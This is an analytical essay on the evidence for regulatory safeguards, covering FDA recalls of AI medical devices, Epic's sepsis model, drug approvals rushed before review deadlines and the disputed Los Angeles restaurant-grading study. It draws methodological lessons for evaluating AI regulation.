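Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and doesn't have to test it on new patients. Lee and colleagues checked the FDA's summaries for any clinical validation, whether on existing patient records or in a trial. Devices with none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

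A second team found a similar pattern. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43 of them.

| Type of device | Number | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on studies missing | 180 | 7.2% |
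| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

### Does validation prevent recalls?

The last two rows of the table suggest another explanation for the first three. Suppose that companies recall 12 percent of devices with hardware and 2 percent of those without, and that validation makes no difference. Suppose also that 60 percent of unvalidated devices contain hardware, but only 20 percent of validated ones do (these shares are invented). The recall rates would then be:

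unvalidated: 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%

validated: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%

In that case, unvalidated devices would have twice the recall rate even though validating them would prevent no recalls. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, but when Ren and colleagues adjusted for it and many other factors, the link became much weaker. For a typical device with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it had none. The uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the gap between them.

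Ren may also have adjusted for too much. The statistical model controlled for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor validation causes those problems, adjusting for them hides part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because someone has to notice a fault and the company has to act on it. A device that misses tumours may never be recalled if nobody notices. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference could also arise because these companies have more customers and better systems for handling complaints.

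Measuring what happens to patients would provide better evidence. The 2026 paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives its main finding in its title. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows that such tests are possible, but the 510(k) route doesn't require them. Lee and colleagues propose requiring trials on new patients, or making clearances expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Either rule would be useful even if it had no effect on recalls, because doctors would know whether a device worked.

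### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it before Wong and colleagues (2021) independently tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it predicted sepsis poorly.

Wong and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

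Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level that the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 of those with sepsis:

share of sepsis cases flagged = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

share of alerts that were correct = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The model therefore missed two-thirds of the cases, and doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it.

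In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. A 2024 study of the original version, also from Michigan, found that predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness were no better than chance. The model had apparently been using signs that doctors already suspected the illness, such as the tests they ordered. These results don't apply to the revised version, which needs its own tests. Neither study measured how many patients the original model harmed or helped.

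### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A check can also fail because reviewers run out of time. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster decisions. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90 percent of applications within 10 months, or within six months for priority drugs.

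Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs that the FDA approved shortly before these deadlines were less safe. They first reported that 14 percent of such drugs later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA replied that the researchers' data contained mistakes. Carpenter accepted that his team had left out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records.

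KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15 percent later received a black box warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 other drugs. The correction narrowed the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change the result noticeably. At the time, the FDA said it had not had a chance to review the new analysis.

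Haste is one possible cause, and another is that the drugs approved at the last minute were riskier to begin with. A drug with worrying or ambiguous trial results takes longer to assess, so FDA reviewers are more likely to still be working on it when the deadline approaches.

Later research makes haste a more plausible explanation for these safety problems. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals cluster before deadlines and again linked these approvals to more safety problems. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drugs approved just before informal deadlines, such as the end of a month, the end of the year and national holidays, also had more adverse effects, including deaths. The end of a month is unrelated to how hard a drug is to assess, but regulators choose which applications to finish first, so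 the drugs approved just before it may still differ from others.

This evidence suggests that a fixed period can push reviewers to finish before they have settled their doubts. It does not show that deadlines do more harm than good, because faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner. The voluntary 30-day American review of frontier models carries a similar risk, although the more likely failure there is that a developer treats an incomplete assessment as reassurance. Letting evaluators extend the period when they can name an unresolved concern would reduce the risk without delaying every model.

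### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, the best evidence that disclosure improves health came from restaurants in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county responded by issuing restaurants with hygiene grade cards from 16 January 1998. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display them in the window.

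Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Restaurants with an A also earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards were introduced. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control. They found that the cards had cut admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent.

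They reached this figure by comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They also compared food poisoning with other digestive illnesses, which restaurant hygiene should not affect.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the result and collected many more years of data. They found that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling when grading began, and they fell in neighbouring counties too. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

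Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test by applying the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model showed a similar "effect" there, although none of the counties had changed its policy.

They also found a fault in the model itself. The comparison should work like this:

effect = (change in food poisoning in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

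The original model allowed the two kinds of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but forced them to follow the same trend elsewhere. In the rest of Southern California, food poisoning actually fell by 0.19 while other digestive illness rose by 0.09 (these are changes in the logarithm of admissions, where −0.20 means a fall of about 18 percent). The original model replaced both numbers with their average, −0.05:

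original model: (−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29

corrected model: (−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

With the correction, and with Southern California as the comparison group, the apparent fall of about a quarter disappears. When Ho and colleagues corrected the model but compared against the whole of the rest of California, they still found a fall of about 18 percent where the cards were compulsory. This fall shrank and lost statistical significance once they added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out. The dispute is therefore largely about which places and illnesses make a fair comparison.

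In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that there was a decline relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors also needed months to visit Los Angeles County's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread slowly. Instead, the supposed effect appeared everywhere at the same time and was the same size. Adding just two earlier years of data also showed that Northern California and Los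 Angeles had followed different trends before grading began, which makes Northern California a poor comparison.

The outbreak is the better explanation, and the 20 percent figure is no longer credible evidence that disclosure reduces illness. But the grades may still have had some effect. Ho and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their paper that sounder methods could miss even a substantial benefit, because hospital admissions for food poisoning are rare and a few outbreaks account for most of them. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue.

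The original figure had already influenced policy by the time anyone re-examined the evidence on illness, almost 15 years later. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after it was published, and officials or commentators cited it in 61 percent of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. Fung, Graham and Weil used the Los Angeles grades as a model for disclosure policy in general.

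### What carries over to AI

These studies' methods apply to AI better than their results do. Researchers can compare AI systems that had a check with those that didn't, or places before and after a disclosure law, and they can run placebo tests on both comparisons. But a 15 percent rate of drug problems can't be used to estimate how often a rushed review of an AI model would miss a danger.

A drug keeps the same chemical formula for decades, so researchers could follow drugs from the 1990s for years. AI products change much faster. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months, which leaves little time to gather data on either version. AI medical devices change more slowly than other AI products, but Epic had still changed its sepsis model before the second Michigan study appeared.

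Injuries must also be frequent enough to count. Suppose that a safeguard cuts incidents by 20 percent, and researchers compare two equally large groups, one with it and one without. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, they need roughly this many incidents in the group without the safeguard:

7.84 × (1 + 0.8) / 0.2² ≈ 353

Such a study is feasible for a hiring tool. If employers wrongly reject 10 percent of suitable applicants, it would need about 3,200 suitable applicants in each group. But there will never be 353 of the catastrophes that frontier laws aim to prevent, so regulators must rely on near misses and other indirect evidence.

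Raw counts of harm are of little use unless researchers also know how many people were exposed. A hiring tool with 50 confirmed wrongful rejections among a million applicants has a rate of 5 per 100,000. One with 10 among 50,000 has a rate of 20 per 100,000, four times as high, although its total is lower. Health researchers know how many people live in Los Angeles, but usually only the companies know how many people their AI systems affect.

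Comparison groups are hardest to find for frontier models. A developer usually releases a model in many places at once, so if California's law makes the model safer, people in Texas benefit too. Comparing the two states would then miss the law's effect. Employers adopt hiring tools at different times, which makes comparison much easier.

To run similar studies, AI regulators would need to collect:

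- an identifier for each version of a system, with the dates of its release and of every significant change
- the number of times people used it and the number of people affected, for each kind of use
- incidents and near misses under one definition, plus regular reviews of randomly chosen decisions, so that the count doesn't depend on complaints
- the tests each system underwent, when they finished and what they found, including for systems that the developer held back
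- the same information for systems or places without the safeguard, beginning at least a few years before it takes effect

The EU could do this with hiring tools. The high-risk rules due in December 2027 will exempt most tools already on the market, so regulators could compare these with newer ones that must comply. Developers with weak products may hurry to sell them before the deadline, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. To check for this, researchers would need data on how the tools performed before the rules began, so regulators would have to start collecting it now.
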